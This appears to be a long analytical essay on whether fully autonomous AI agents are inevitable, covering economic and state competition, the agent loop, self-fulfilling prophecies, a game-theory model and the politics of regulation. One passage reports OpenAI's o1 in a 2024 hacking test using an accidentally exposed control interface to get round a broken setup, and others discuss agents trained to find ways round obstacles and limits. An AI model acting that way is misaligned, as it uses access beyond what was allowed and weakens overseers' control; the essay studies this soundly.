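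The proof has other gaps. V is the value to the user, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, and a law can make the user pay for that harm. Extra abilities can also put the user at risk. Banks fit safes with time locks that even the manager can't open at night, so that robbers have no reason to threaten the manager. Similarly, a fraudster who tricks an email assistant gains much less if the assistant can't make payments.

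Gwern also makes the less familiar claim that acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. A system learning to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will do better if it can request more photographs of cats. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements contains few successes to learn from. If the arm can instead try its best guess and adjust, it will improve. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

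These examples are convincing evidence about training but weaker evidence about what companies will release. AlphaGo's moves affected nothing outside a simulated board. A system can request photographs while it learns and afterwards leave every decision to a vet. Developers could in principle train a system as an agent and then sell it as a tool, although it might need only small changes to become an agent again.

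Gwern accepts that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry that many systems might fail at once "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", although the pressure to adopt them will remain. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, which Gwern lists for further reading, predicts that specialised tools will win economically. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, takes Gwern's argument further, calling it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of building fully agentic AI. That prediction may be sensible, but it depends on a view of how people respond to economic pressure, and Gwern's argument only establishes that the pressure exists.

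The argument about bottlenecks is also weaker than it seems, because it is about human labour, while the dispute over full autonomy is about human control. Checking every invoice takes up a clerk's time, but a rule that stops the software from paying more than £500 takes almost no time, however many invoices arrive. An employer can therefore save nearly all the clerk's wages and still keep the limit.

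High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, is a good example. Gwern observes that a trading firm can't have many people in the process, and cites Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. American regulators already required brokers to have automatic checks that block orders outside set limits, and they later fined Knight $12 million because its checks were inadequate. These checks add very little delay and don't require a person to approve each trade.

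So the case for agents that carry out many steps without approval is strong, but it is much weaker for agents that can write their way past any limit, since an employer gains from removing a limit only when it blocks something worth doing. Sometimes it will, as with the dentist's website for which the agent had no function, and some customers will pay for an agent that can get past such obstacles. How hard the market pushes towards full autonomy would depend on how often that happens and how much the failures cost.

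Current practice fits this distinction. In the EY and PYMNTS surveys, far more organisations used agents than let them make important decisions. This may not last, because managers may just be waiting until the agents are more reliable.

Drago accepts that employers will want to replace workers. He hopes for what he calls a countermarket, in which workers pay for software that keeps them competitive. He compares this to the way demand for McDonald's helped create demand for Ozempic. Because there are more workers than employers, sellers of this software would have more customers than sellers of software that replaces workers, and could improve their product faster. He admits that he can't guarantee success, but he thinks developers should start now, because people who have already lost their jobs can't pay for the tools that might have kept them employed.

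Drago proposes, among other products, a personal model that completes tasks and trades information for its owner, which his own company is developing. By any ordinary definition this is an AI agent, owned by a worker instead of an employer. His alternative to replacing workers would still involve billions of agents.

### Competition between states

A government could ban worker-replacing agents even if employers wanted them, but Barnett and colleagues argue that a country that did so would fall behind. Dafoe has proposed a mechanism that would explain why. On his account, economic and military competition acts on societies somewhat as natural selection acts on species. Societies that adopt a powerful technology grow richer or better armed, so those that decline it lose ground. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result, because a government that sees the harm may still adopt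 the technology if it expects its rivals to.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) explains why AI is especially exposed to this kind of competition. He classes it with steam engines and electricity as a general purpose technology, useful in many processes and leading to further inventions. Some of these technologies are also strategic, and a country can hardly be a great power without mature versions of them. AI's civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, which makes arms control harder than it would be for a purely military technology. He warns that a race can lead the parties to sacrifice whatever stands in the way of winning, including safety, privacy and equality. Ungoverned competition could eventually pull humanity towards whatever competes best, whether that is good or bad.

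Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* gives this mechanism some support. It argues that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others, and that the structure of the international system affects how much competition leaders face. If this is right, the pressure is real but varies. Governments that feel safer can adopt a technology more slowly, so an agreement that made rivals feel safer would weaken some of the pressure that is supposed to make agreements impossible.

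In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, describes a competition over which armed forces can learn to use AI well, rather than an all-out race. He notes that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence department's budget. He considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, given the military incentives, but favours narrower "circuit breakers". His position, like the trading case, suggests that competition may rule out abstaining from autonomy altogether but still leave room for limits on it.

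Selection is also slower and less thorough than the comparison with nature implies. Keller, who thinks modern economies favour democracy, points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. A backward state risked conquest in the age of feudalism, but a state with nuclear weapons can fall behind economically for decades without anyone invading it.

Some critics object that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. People may develop better ways to coordinate, perhaps with the help of AI, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose which technologies to pursue. One reply is that such a change might take between one and five centuries, while the problems of AI will arrive within 50 years. The reply seems right about a civilisation that acts as one. But a ban on a particular kind of agent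 requires only an agreement among the states able to build it, and those states are few if building it takes the most advanced chips and very large data centres.

Dafoe draws a different lesson from competition than Barnett and colleagues do. He thinks global institutions strong enough to govern powerful AI may be necessary, though he calls building them a "historically unparalleled challenge". The premise about falling behind is therefore a good reason to expect that few countries will give up worker-replacing agents on their own, but a much weaker reason to think that the leading countries could not give them up together. Barnett and colleagues add little on that point because they mostly discuss bans by single governments.

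### From predictor to agent

Another argument for the inevitability of agents is based on how AI models work. On this argument, a company that set out to sell only tools might find that it had already made most of an agent.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given the opening of a recipe, it produces likely next lines, and nothing else happens. To make an agent from it, a programmer writes a short program that repeats four steps:

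1. Give the model a text that contains the goal, a list of available functions and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Let the model continue the text with a next action, such as a request to open a file.
3. Carry out the action and add the result to the record.
4. Return to the first step, unless the model has written that the task is finished.

The model is still predicting text, but some of that text consists of commands that a computer carries out. If a command refers to a file that doesn't exist, the error message goes into the text, and the most likely continuation is an attempt to find the file somewhere else.

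A model trained only to predict text can learn to imitate agents because people wrote the text, and people make plans. To predict the next line of a repair guide well, a model has to keep track of what the repairer is trying to achieve. Gwern had thought the idea that a tool might contain something like a planner was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, a text-prediction model from 2020, turned out to imitate agents well. Decision Transformer later made the link between prediction and action explicit. It trained a model on recordings of games, each labelled with the score that the player went on to achieve. When asked for the moves that would accompany a high score, the model played well, although it had only learned to predict.

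By one account, it took only a few weeks in the summer of 2020 for someone to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it run by itself. The early attempts were unreliable, but today's widely used coding agents run on the same basic loop, which leaves little doubt that a sufficiently capable predictor can serve as the core of a useful agent.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a different path to the same result. Suppose a firm asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reduce late payments. A good plan uses all the firm's resources, including the tool itself, so the best plan may well be to let the tool chase the debtors. A manager can still reject this advice, but that means turning down what may be the most effective plan on offer.

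More worryingly, training may produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. To prepare a model for long tasks, developers let it attempt many of them, score the results, and adjust the model so that whatever it did in successful attempts becomes more likely. The score usually depends much more on whether the model succeeded than on how. If persisting after a failure and finding ways round obstacles help in most tasks, training will strengthen both habits.

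*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make a model docile just by wanting it to be. Its main example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on a hacking exercise in 2024. The model had to retrieve hidden text from another program, but a fault had prevented that program from starting. The model searched the test network, found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the hidden text.

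Nobody had suggested that method, but OpenAI had asked for the hidden text. The episode is good evidence that a trained model can find methods nobody specified, but weaker evidence that training gives a model goals nobody specified. Such goals would be a larger obstacle for a company that wanted to sell only tools. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of how tool-like a model is, so it is hard to say how much of its persistence comes from long-task training and how much was already present in the predictor.

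Some people doubt that this makes tools obsolete. They argue that training on a fixed body of text is the most efficient way to turn computing power into general ability. Most of the intelligence would then be in a large predictor that takes no actions, and smaller agents would consult it. They may be right about the efficiency, but that would make it easier to turn a tool into an agent, because anyone with access to the predictor would already have the expensive part of an agent.

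This route still depends on people deciding to write the loop, give the program access to files or money, and pay for training on long tasks. A developer could decline to do any of these, and some researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want to build capable systems that are not agents. The technical argument therefore shows that restraint has to begin early, not that agents are inevitable. A government that banned only agents would have to watch everyone with access to a capable model, since a competent programmer can write a basic loop in an afternoon. Restricting the training of those models would mean watching only the few companies able to afford it.

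Unlike the argument from competition, the technical argument hardly depends on what people believe about the future. The loop works whether or not the programmer thinks agents are inevitable. Beliefs have more effect on funding for the model inside the loop, because a company's directors are more likely to pay for years of training on long tasks if they expect their rivals to do the same.

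## Whether predicting AI agents helps bring them about

A company that pays for years of training because it expects its rivals to do so may give those rivals a reason to start. Robert K. Merton, the sociologist whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous discovery, named this sort of process the self-fulfilling prophecy. He defined it in 1948 as a false belief that leads people to act in a new way, which makes the belief come true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it has lent most of that money out.

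A self-fulfilling prophecy has to be false at the start. If a bank was already insolvent before a run, the depositors' fear was correct and did not cause the insolvency. Likewise, if somebody was going to build fully autonomous agents whatever people believed, the prediction was already true and did not help bring them about. A critic therefore has to show both that believers acted on the inevitability claim and that without the belief, agents would have come later, in another form or not at all.

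*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) tests for this by asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and gives her harder work, and the pupil does well. If a lower opinion would have led to worse results, the opinion was self-fulfilling. If she would have done well anyway, the teacher had merely noticed her talent. Merton required the belief to be false, but Biggs also allows it to be arbitrary. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was violent beforehand, but we can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had waited. AI companies are more like the crowd than Merton's bank, because what each company would do depends on what the others do.

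The inevitability claim is that somebody will build AI agents whatever people do. Believing the claim can't make it true, at least for the time when people made it. If people built agents only because they believed the claim, they wouldn't have built them had they disbelieved it. The forecast that agents would arrive would then be correct, but the inevitability claim would be false because people could have prevented them.

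In many cases, the prediction would be only part of the reason agents come about. Suppose fully autonomous agents have a 70% chance of existing by 2035 if people regard them as optional, and 85% if people regard them as certain. The belief that they are certain would then add 15 percentage points, which is enough to worry about but far from the whole explanation. Or the belief might bring agents forward from 2036 to 2031, which Barnett and colleagues could accept.

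### How a theory changes the thing it describes

Scholars of finance call the power of a theory or forecast to alter its subject "performativity". The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in a 1956 BBC talk that a person who says "I do" at a wedding is doing something rather than reporting it. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* applies the idea to mathematical models, which can affect markets once traders and regulators use them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had earlier distinguished several grades of the effect in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). One of them, Barnesian performativity, is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes and is close to Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy.

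| Grade | What happens | An example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the theory | A bank's strategy paper cites a forecast of agents |
| Effective | Using it makes a difference | The bank hires 50 engineers whom it would not otherwise have hired |
| Barnesian | Using it makes the world more like the theory | Because many banks hire, agents arrive closer to the forecast date |
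| Counterperformative | Using it makes the world less like the theory | Banks rush out agents that lose customers' money, and regulators ban them |

MacKenzie's main case was the Black–Scholes formula of 1973, which gives a price for an option, a contract that lets its owner buy or sell something later at a fixed price. At first, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago often differed from the formula. Traders then carried sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor, bought options that were cheap by comparison and sold those that were expensive, and market prices moved towards the formula. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices matched the formula less closely. MacKenzie suggested that the theory may have contributed to the crash, since some investors followed a strategy derived from it of selling as prices fell.

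Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that both ends of the performativity scale are uninteresting. At the weak end, it is trivially true that people's ideas affect markets, because people make markets. At the strong end, hardly anyone believes that traders could have made any formula come true if enough authoritative people had proposed it. Critics of the inevitability claim can easily show generic performativity by finding the claim in company documents and speeches, but they need to show Barnesian performativity, in which using the claim helps make it true.

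*Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) makes the sharper complaint that the theory is ad hoc. If a successful prediction shows performativity and a failed one shows counterperformativity, no result could count against the theory. This is a fair criticism of careless uses. MacKenzie and Bamford partly avoid it by defining counterperformativity narrowly, as a case in which using a model undermines the model's assumptions. Under that definition, someone who thinks a forecast of agents defeated itself would have to identify the accident and show that managers rushed because of the forecast.

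Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, objects in *Performativity* that the word blurs the difference between constituting something and causing it. A couple's vows are part of what makes them married. Similarly, investors' confidence is part of what makes a share expensive. But confidence in AI agents can only cause engineers to attempt one that files tax returns. The tax office will still reject a return with the wrong figures, however widely people believe in agents.

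Warnings can also help bring about what they warn against. Yudkowsky has spent decades arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but his account shows how people can believe a warning's forecast while ignoring its advice.

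### Moore's law

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how promises about technology affect the people who make and hear them. In 2006, Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and two colleagues called expectations "generative" because they guide work, make it look legitimate and attract money. Van Lente and Arie Rip had earlier traced how an option can turn into a promise, then a requirement, then a necessity. For example, an engineer mentions that an agent could probably handle travel expenses, and a manager promises one to the board. A year later the agent is a target in the budget, and an engineer who doubts that it will work has to explain why the team is late.

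The standard example is Moore's law. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon but raises the risk that a flaw will ruin the chip, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip-maker Fairchild, plotted this number for recent years, saw that it had doubled annually, and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The forecast was quite accurate.

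Disco and van der Meulen (2009) argue that technical procedures alone can't explain why Moore's law has held so well. Companies, scientists and governments judge their own work and their rivals' by the law, and aim for the values it predicts. A shared forecast gives an industry's many suppliers the same date to work to. A company that makes machines for etching chips has to begin years before anyone needs them, and it will lose money if the companies that make lenses and design software are working to a different date.

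Mollick (2006) shows that people also adjusted Moore's law to the industry. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to about two. He expected that a new type of memory chip would soon use up the gains from clever design. But background radiation disturbed the new chips and they failed, so progress slowed sooner than he had predicted. By the early 1980s people were applying the law mainly to memory chips, which had more transistors than microprocessors and so still fit it. A popular version gives the doubling time as 18 months. Mollick concludes that the law looks like one accurate prediction only because a series of different laws replaced each other.

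Mollick still thinks Moore's law became a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if engineers revise a prophecy whenever events depart from it, its record of success is weak evidence of its influence. There is also no chip industry that developed without the law to serve as a comparison, so nobody can say how fast progress would have been otherwise. Belief in the law could coordinate the work without removing the physical obstacles. Few companies had ever had more reason to believe in it than Intel, which said in 2015 that its doubling time had stretched to about two and a half years.

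The claim that agents are inevitable would help an industry coordinate much less than Moore's law did, because it gives suppliers no number or date. A forecast that agents will finish week-long programming projects by a particular year is a closer parallel, because a data-centre company can plan around it.

### Investors, engineers and customers

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan argues that talk of AGI fulfils itself. He writes that investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that appear to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, so the future "narrows to match the prediction". Each of these effects is plausible, but they depend on different beliefs.

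Investors only need to think that agents are likely enough to succeed for an investment to be profitable. Suppose a £10 million stake in an agent company will be worth £15 million if agents succeed and nothing if they fail. An investor who is certain of success expects £15 million, and one who puts the chance at 90% expects £13.5 million, so both will buy. An investor who puts it at 60% expects £9 million and won't. Critics who persuaded investors that agents were very likely but not inevitable would therefore hardly reduce investment.

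Investment helps fulfill a prophecy about technology only if it produces something that works, so a high valuation by itself is no evidence that the prophecy is coming true. Biggs describes the scheme that Charles Ponzi ran in Boston in 1920, which promised a 50% return in 45 days from trading postal coupons. Ponzi never attempted the trade. He paid early investors with later investors' money, the sums invested quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July alone. Their belief in high returns was self-fulfilling for a while and then collapsed. Investors in AI could similarly raise the price of a company for years without making its agents reliable. The comparison is limited, because they have also paid for coding agents that millions of people use.

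The claim that agents are inevitable probably matters more to engineers. An engineer who dislikes the idea of replacing accountants may still take the job if she thinks someone else would otherwise do the work. If a thousand engineers reason this way, the company fills its posts partly because each of them expected it to. This resembles Merton's bank, where each withdrawal made little difference but together they ruined it. The reasoning is least convincing for the most talented. If Drago is right that very few researchers can advance the leading models, some of them are hard to replace, and one who joins because she thinks her refusal would change nothing may be mistaken.

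Biggs's explanation of bank runs fits customers well, because they worry about falling behind. A depositor who hears a doubtful rumour loses little by withdrawing her savings, but could lose all of them by waiting. Suppose a trial of an agent costs a company £50,000, and being without one would cost it £2 million if its competitors' agents turned out to work. The trial is worth buying if the manager thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that those agents will work. She doesn't have to believe that agents are inevitable, or even likely. Pollock and Williams describe industry analysts, who research the future of a technology and sell their conclusions to such managers.

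A manager may buy a trial of an AI agent out of fear and then not renew it. Biggs reports an experiment on a music website that displayed how often people had downloaded each song. Partway through, the researchers secretly reversed the figures, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Users then downloaded the formerly unpopular songs more and the popular ones less, but over time the best songs became more popular again. If agents are like songs, talk about them can determine who tries them first but has less influence on which ones last.

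### What four governments wrote about AI

Governments can act on an expectation by creating universities, grants and laws. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines how China, the United States, France and Germany described AI in their national strategies. It covers 14 documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, including defence strategies, expert reports and a speech by the French president Emmanuel Macron. Bareis and Katzenbach read each document closely, grouped its themes, and worked out how the themes fitted together into a story. They focused more on the structure of the argument than on the policies.

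All four countries told nearly the same story, in which AI is a revolution already under way and countries that fall behind will lose wealth and security. The German technology strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". A US defence document predicted that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with weapons systems irrelevant to its defence. In this story, the results are also uncertain, so the nation needs leadership, which its government will provide. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the revolution is already under way, because if AI sweeps over society like a natural force, it is hard to see what there is to lead.

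The governments promised very different futures. Germany wanted AI for manufacturing and stressed ethical principles. France presented it as a humanist project with uses in medicine and clean transport. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American companies and workers, while China hoped to monitor and manage society. Bareis and Katzenbach call each of these a sociotechnical imaginary, which is science and technology studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared, institutionally supported picture of a desirable future reached through technology. The variety is some evidence against determinism, since all four governments called AI inevitable but disagreed about what to do with it.

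Bareis and Katzenbach infer that the strategies may produce a lock-in. A government that announces an AI future funds research centres and companies and writes rules for them. The people who work there then have an interest in continuing, and politicians who promised success would be embarrassed to stop. After some years, continuing is much easier than changing course. This is the same mechanism as Hughes's technological momentum, with public promises added.

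In their abstract, Bareis and Katzenbach write without qualification that the strategies have a "performative lock-in function", but later they write more cautiously that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road" and that they expect resistance and setbacks. *The Stories We Govern By* repeats the unqualified claim. But a close reading of documents can show only that governments told the same story, not that the story caused the spending. A government that had already decided to fund AI for ordinary economic reasons would have written much the same document to justify the decision. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could compare budgets in countries that had similar industries but described AI differently, or check whether the language came before the money.

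The article itself also contains some evidence against a tight lock-in. Bareis and Katzenbach note that governments update and even abandon these strategies, and that American AI policy changed substantially after the 2016 election. The documents also concern AI in general, and nearly all predate GPT-3. A state could be fully committed to AI in hospitals and factories and still forbid agents that exceed human limits through writing.

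### When a rival's belief decides the outcome

Fisher and Severini emphasise the role of rivals' expectations, and a simple game shows when those expectations matter. Two firms each decide whether to build fully autonomous agents or refrain. If both refrain, they sell safer products at a good profit. If only one builds, it takes the other's customers but bears the risk of a disaster and a public backlash. If both build, they share that risk and compete on price. The numbers are the value of each result to the firm whose choice is in the left-hand column.

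| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refrains | 4 | 0 |
| Firm builds | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the firm gives to its rival refraining. The firm can expect 4p if it refrains, and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it builds. It does better to refrain when

4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will refrain from building agents. Refraining has an expected payoff of 3.2 and building 2.8, so both refrain and each receives 4. Then the directors of both firms read several confident essays on the inevitability of agents, and their estimates fall to 50%. Refraining now has an expected payoff of 2 and building 2.5. Both firms build, each receives 2, and both conclude that the essays were right, although the only thing that changed was what each firm expected of the other.

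Restraint is harder to sustain with more firms. If a single builder does as much damage as several, a firm with five rivals will refrain only if it puts the chance that all five refrain above 2/3. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the firm builds. To refrain, it would have to be about 92% sure of each rival.

If the value of building alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company with such agents could take most of the market, building is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than 4p for every possible p. The firm then builds even if it is certain that its rival will refrain. Both firms would still prefer that neither build, but only a change in the payoffs would change what they do, not essays about inevitability or criticism of those essays. For example, a penalty of 1.5 on any firm that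 builds would restore the first kind of game, with a threshold of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

In general, if building alone is worth b, a firm should refrain when p > 2/(6 − b). The threshold is 67% when b is 3 and 80% when b is 3.5. Once b reaches 4, the value of mutual restraint, the firm has no reason to refrain at any level of trust. The inevitability claim can therefore be self-fulfilling in this way only if a company would rather have nobody build than be the only builder.

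Barnett and colleagues would say that b is high, because they expect an agent that replaces workers to bring quick and overwhelming advantages. A high b seems likely for agents that do long jobs within fixed limits. It is less clear for agents that can write code to get past those limits, because that ability may add little profit and could lead to expensive failures. If so, expectations would matter most for fully autonomous agents, which Mitchell and colleagues want companies not to build.

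Talk can also change directors' estimate of b, the value of building alone. If the true value is 3 but forecasts of an enormous market persuade them that it is 5, they will build regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. A critic would then need to correct their estimate of b, because reassuring them about other companies would not change their decision.

Biggs would not call every version of this game a self-fulfilling prophecy. His definition requires at least some of the people involved to misunderstand what is happening and think that their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this, so the practice is only a convention. AI executives who say openly that they would slow down if their competitors did are in the same position. Conventions can be easier to change, because nobody has to be talked out of an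 error. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right one Sunday morning in September 1967, after the government had made sure that every driver expected the others to switch.

### Talk of a race

Biggs calls the equivalent process between states reactive conflict. One side believes that the other is aggressive and attacks it, and the other side fights back. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, applied a similar idea to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They separated the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that such talk can discourage governments from discussing safety with each other and can start a race where there was none.

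The "missile gap" is a well-known precedent. After the Sputnik satellite launch in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States already had more, and it went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force too, and by around 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

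The missile gap looks like a false belief that helped produce the race it described. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, supported that reading in a 1967 speech, saying that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that each side's building prompted the other's. But the Kennedy administration approved most of the Minuteman missiles after it had learned that the gap did not exist. Correcting the mistake did not stop the programme, which by then had support from the air force, Congress and manufacturers. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

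In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to develop "fifth generation" computers that could reason and converse. American and British commentators warned that Japan would dominate computing, and fear of falling behind led both governments to start their own programmes the following year. The US defence department eventually spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, and Britain's Alvey programme cost about £350 million. None of the three countries got the intelligent machines that the planners had described, because researchers did not yet know how to make them. By the early 1990s enthusiasm and funding had fallen sharply.

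Today's researchers know much more about how to make agents, so a similar scare could have larger effects. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence for many Americans' claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world. He fears that American policies based on this claim could push China into such a race. He cannot rule out a secret programme, because a government would not publish evidence of one. Bareis and Katzenbach report that China's 2017 plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition", but the plan is better evidence of competition to sell robots and medical software than of a race to build superintelligence.

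Some writers use Merton's phrase more loosely. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) refers to a "self-fulfilling prophecy of inevitable AI-driven militarism" and describes how armed forces and technology companies treat the war in Ukraine as a laboratory. One of its cases is Project Maven, an American programme that began in 2017 as a pilot for detecting objects in images and now supports Ukrainian operations. Stories about unstoppable AI may well have helped such projects win contracts. But an army short of soldiers and ammunition has a strong reason to try any system that might work, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a prophecy in Ukraine.

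### What evidence of causation would look like

Biggs considers experiments the strongest proof that a belief can fulfil itself. A researcher could give half of a group of investors an article that calls agents inevitable and the other half an article that calls them likely but avoidable, then ask everyone to divide a budget. The results would probably understate the effect of a sincerely held belief. Biggs reports that placebos reduce pain by about 0.27 standard deviations in ordinary clinical trials, where patients know they may be getting a dummy drug, and by 0.85 in experiments that tell patients they are getting an effective painkiller. Even a good experiment on investors would only measure how individuals divide a budget, and could not show what a whole industry would have built.

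Researchers can instead look for moments when beliefs changed suddenly and the facts did not. These are rare in AI. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 changed many people's expectations, but it also gave them a working product, and the investment that followed may have been a response to either the expectations or the product. Researchers can also check whether earlier facts already explain the outcome. Economic historians did this for American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, which is the best-known example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They found that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Biggs concludes that runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but that there is "scant evidence" that they often destroyed solvent ones. False beliefs therefore seem to have caused much disruption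 and delay but relatively few of the failures.

O'Sullivan argues from incentives and history, and Bareis and Katzenbach interpret documents. Both approaches can identify a mechanism, but neither can show how many agents were built because of it or how many years earlier they arrived. Private records from the time of a decision would be more useful, because they can show what people believed before they knew the outcome.

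In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. The email is unusually direct evidence that a belief in inevitability helped to create a competitor to Google, though Altman was also trying to persuade Musk and may have had other motives. It is weaker evidence that the belief was self-fulfilling, because Google and DeepMind were already working towards general AI. Without OpenAI they might have moved more slowly or kept their models private for longer, but the email doesn't show whether they would have stopped short of agents.

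## Who gains from the claim, and how it is used against regulation

Altman sent that email before OpenAI existed, so he seems to have believed something close to the inevitability claim before he had an AI company to promote. Besides sincerity, critics care whether the claim's proponents gain from it and whether it changes policy, though we can't judge from the answers whether the claim is true.

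### A job advertisement as a test case

The Mechanize essay ends with the question "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and a notice that the company is hiring software engineers. Barnett and colleagues therefore gain if engineers accept their argument, though they probably believe it too. In a 2023 review written before they founded the company, Besiroglu and Erdil argued that AI able to replace workers could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast, although they did not think high confidence was justified.

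The advertisement doesn't contradict itself, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change when agents arrive. But the inevitability claim alone is no reason to apply. If somebody will build the agents anyway, an engineer who joins Mechanize can only bring them forward, so her choice should depend on whether sooner is better. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that it is, because they expect full automation to bring material abundance and cures that lengthen billions of lives, and they think these benefits will probably far exceed the costs. An engineer who expected the opposite could agree that agents are inevitable and still work for a group that campaigns to delay them. The claim mainly helps a recruiter reassure engineers who would feel responsible for other people's lost jobs.

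A speaker who stands to gain from a claim can still be right, so the advertisement isn't a reason to dismiss the whole essay, as some readers will. The speaker's motive can make their word useless as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a disinterested expert would assert it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing her assert it should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. If a company would assert it 90% of the time in either case, hearing the company assert it should leave the estimate at 50%.

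Barnett and colleagues also offer arguments, which readers can check without trusting them. Their stake in the claim doesn't weaken their history of aluminium, but it is a reason to look for cases they left out, such as the Aztecs' lack of carts.

### Inevitabilism

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, called this kind of talk "inevitabilism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), her book about companies that collect data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it. She meant the doctrine that a world full of such technology is coming whatever people want. "Inevitability rhetoric is designed to render us helpless and passive," she says in Smith School of Business' *Don’t Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*.

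Zuboff's (2019) best example is from 2009, when the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Eric Schmidt, who then ran Google, said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff replies that it is surveillance capitalism that retains the information, not search engines. In her view, Schmidt had described a commercial decision as though it were a technical necessity. She is right that a search engine doesn't have to keep this information. DuckDuckGo, which launched in 2008, doesn't keep its users' search histories.

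The example is less convincing as evidence of intent, because Schmidt may have been describing his industry's habits loosely, with no plan to make people feel helpless. A reviewer for the London School of Economics' blog, LSE (2019), also finds a tension in Zuboff's position, because she opposes determinism while her own theory of history relies on descriptions of ideology. One could add that if an ideology can suppress resistance as reliably as Zuboff suggests, surveillance capitalism itself looks difficult to stop.

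### From "essential" to an obstacle

In 2025 the AI Now Institute described how American politicians came to treat regulation as a barrier to innovation. In 2023 AI companies said they were worried about safety and wanted rules, and Altman told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, according to the institute, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

The turning point was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President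 Biden's order on AI and replaced it with one that targeted barriers to American innovation. The European Union then dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI.

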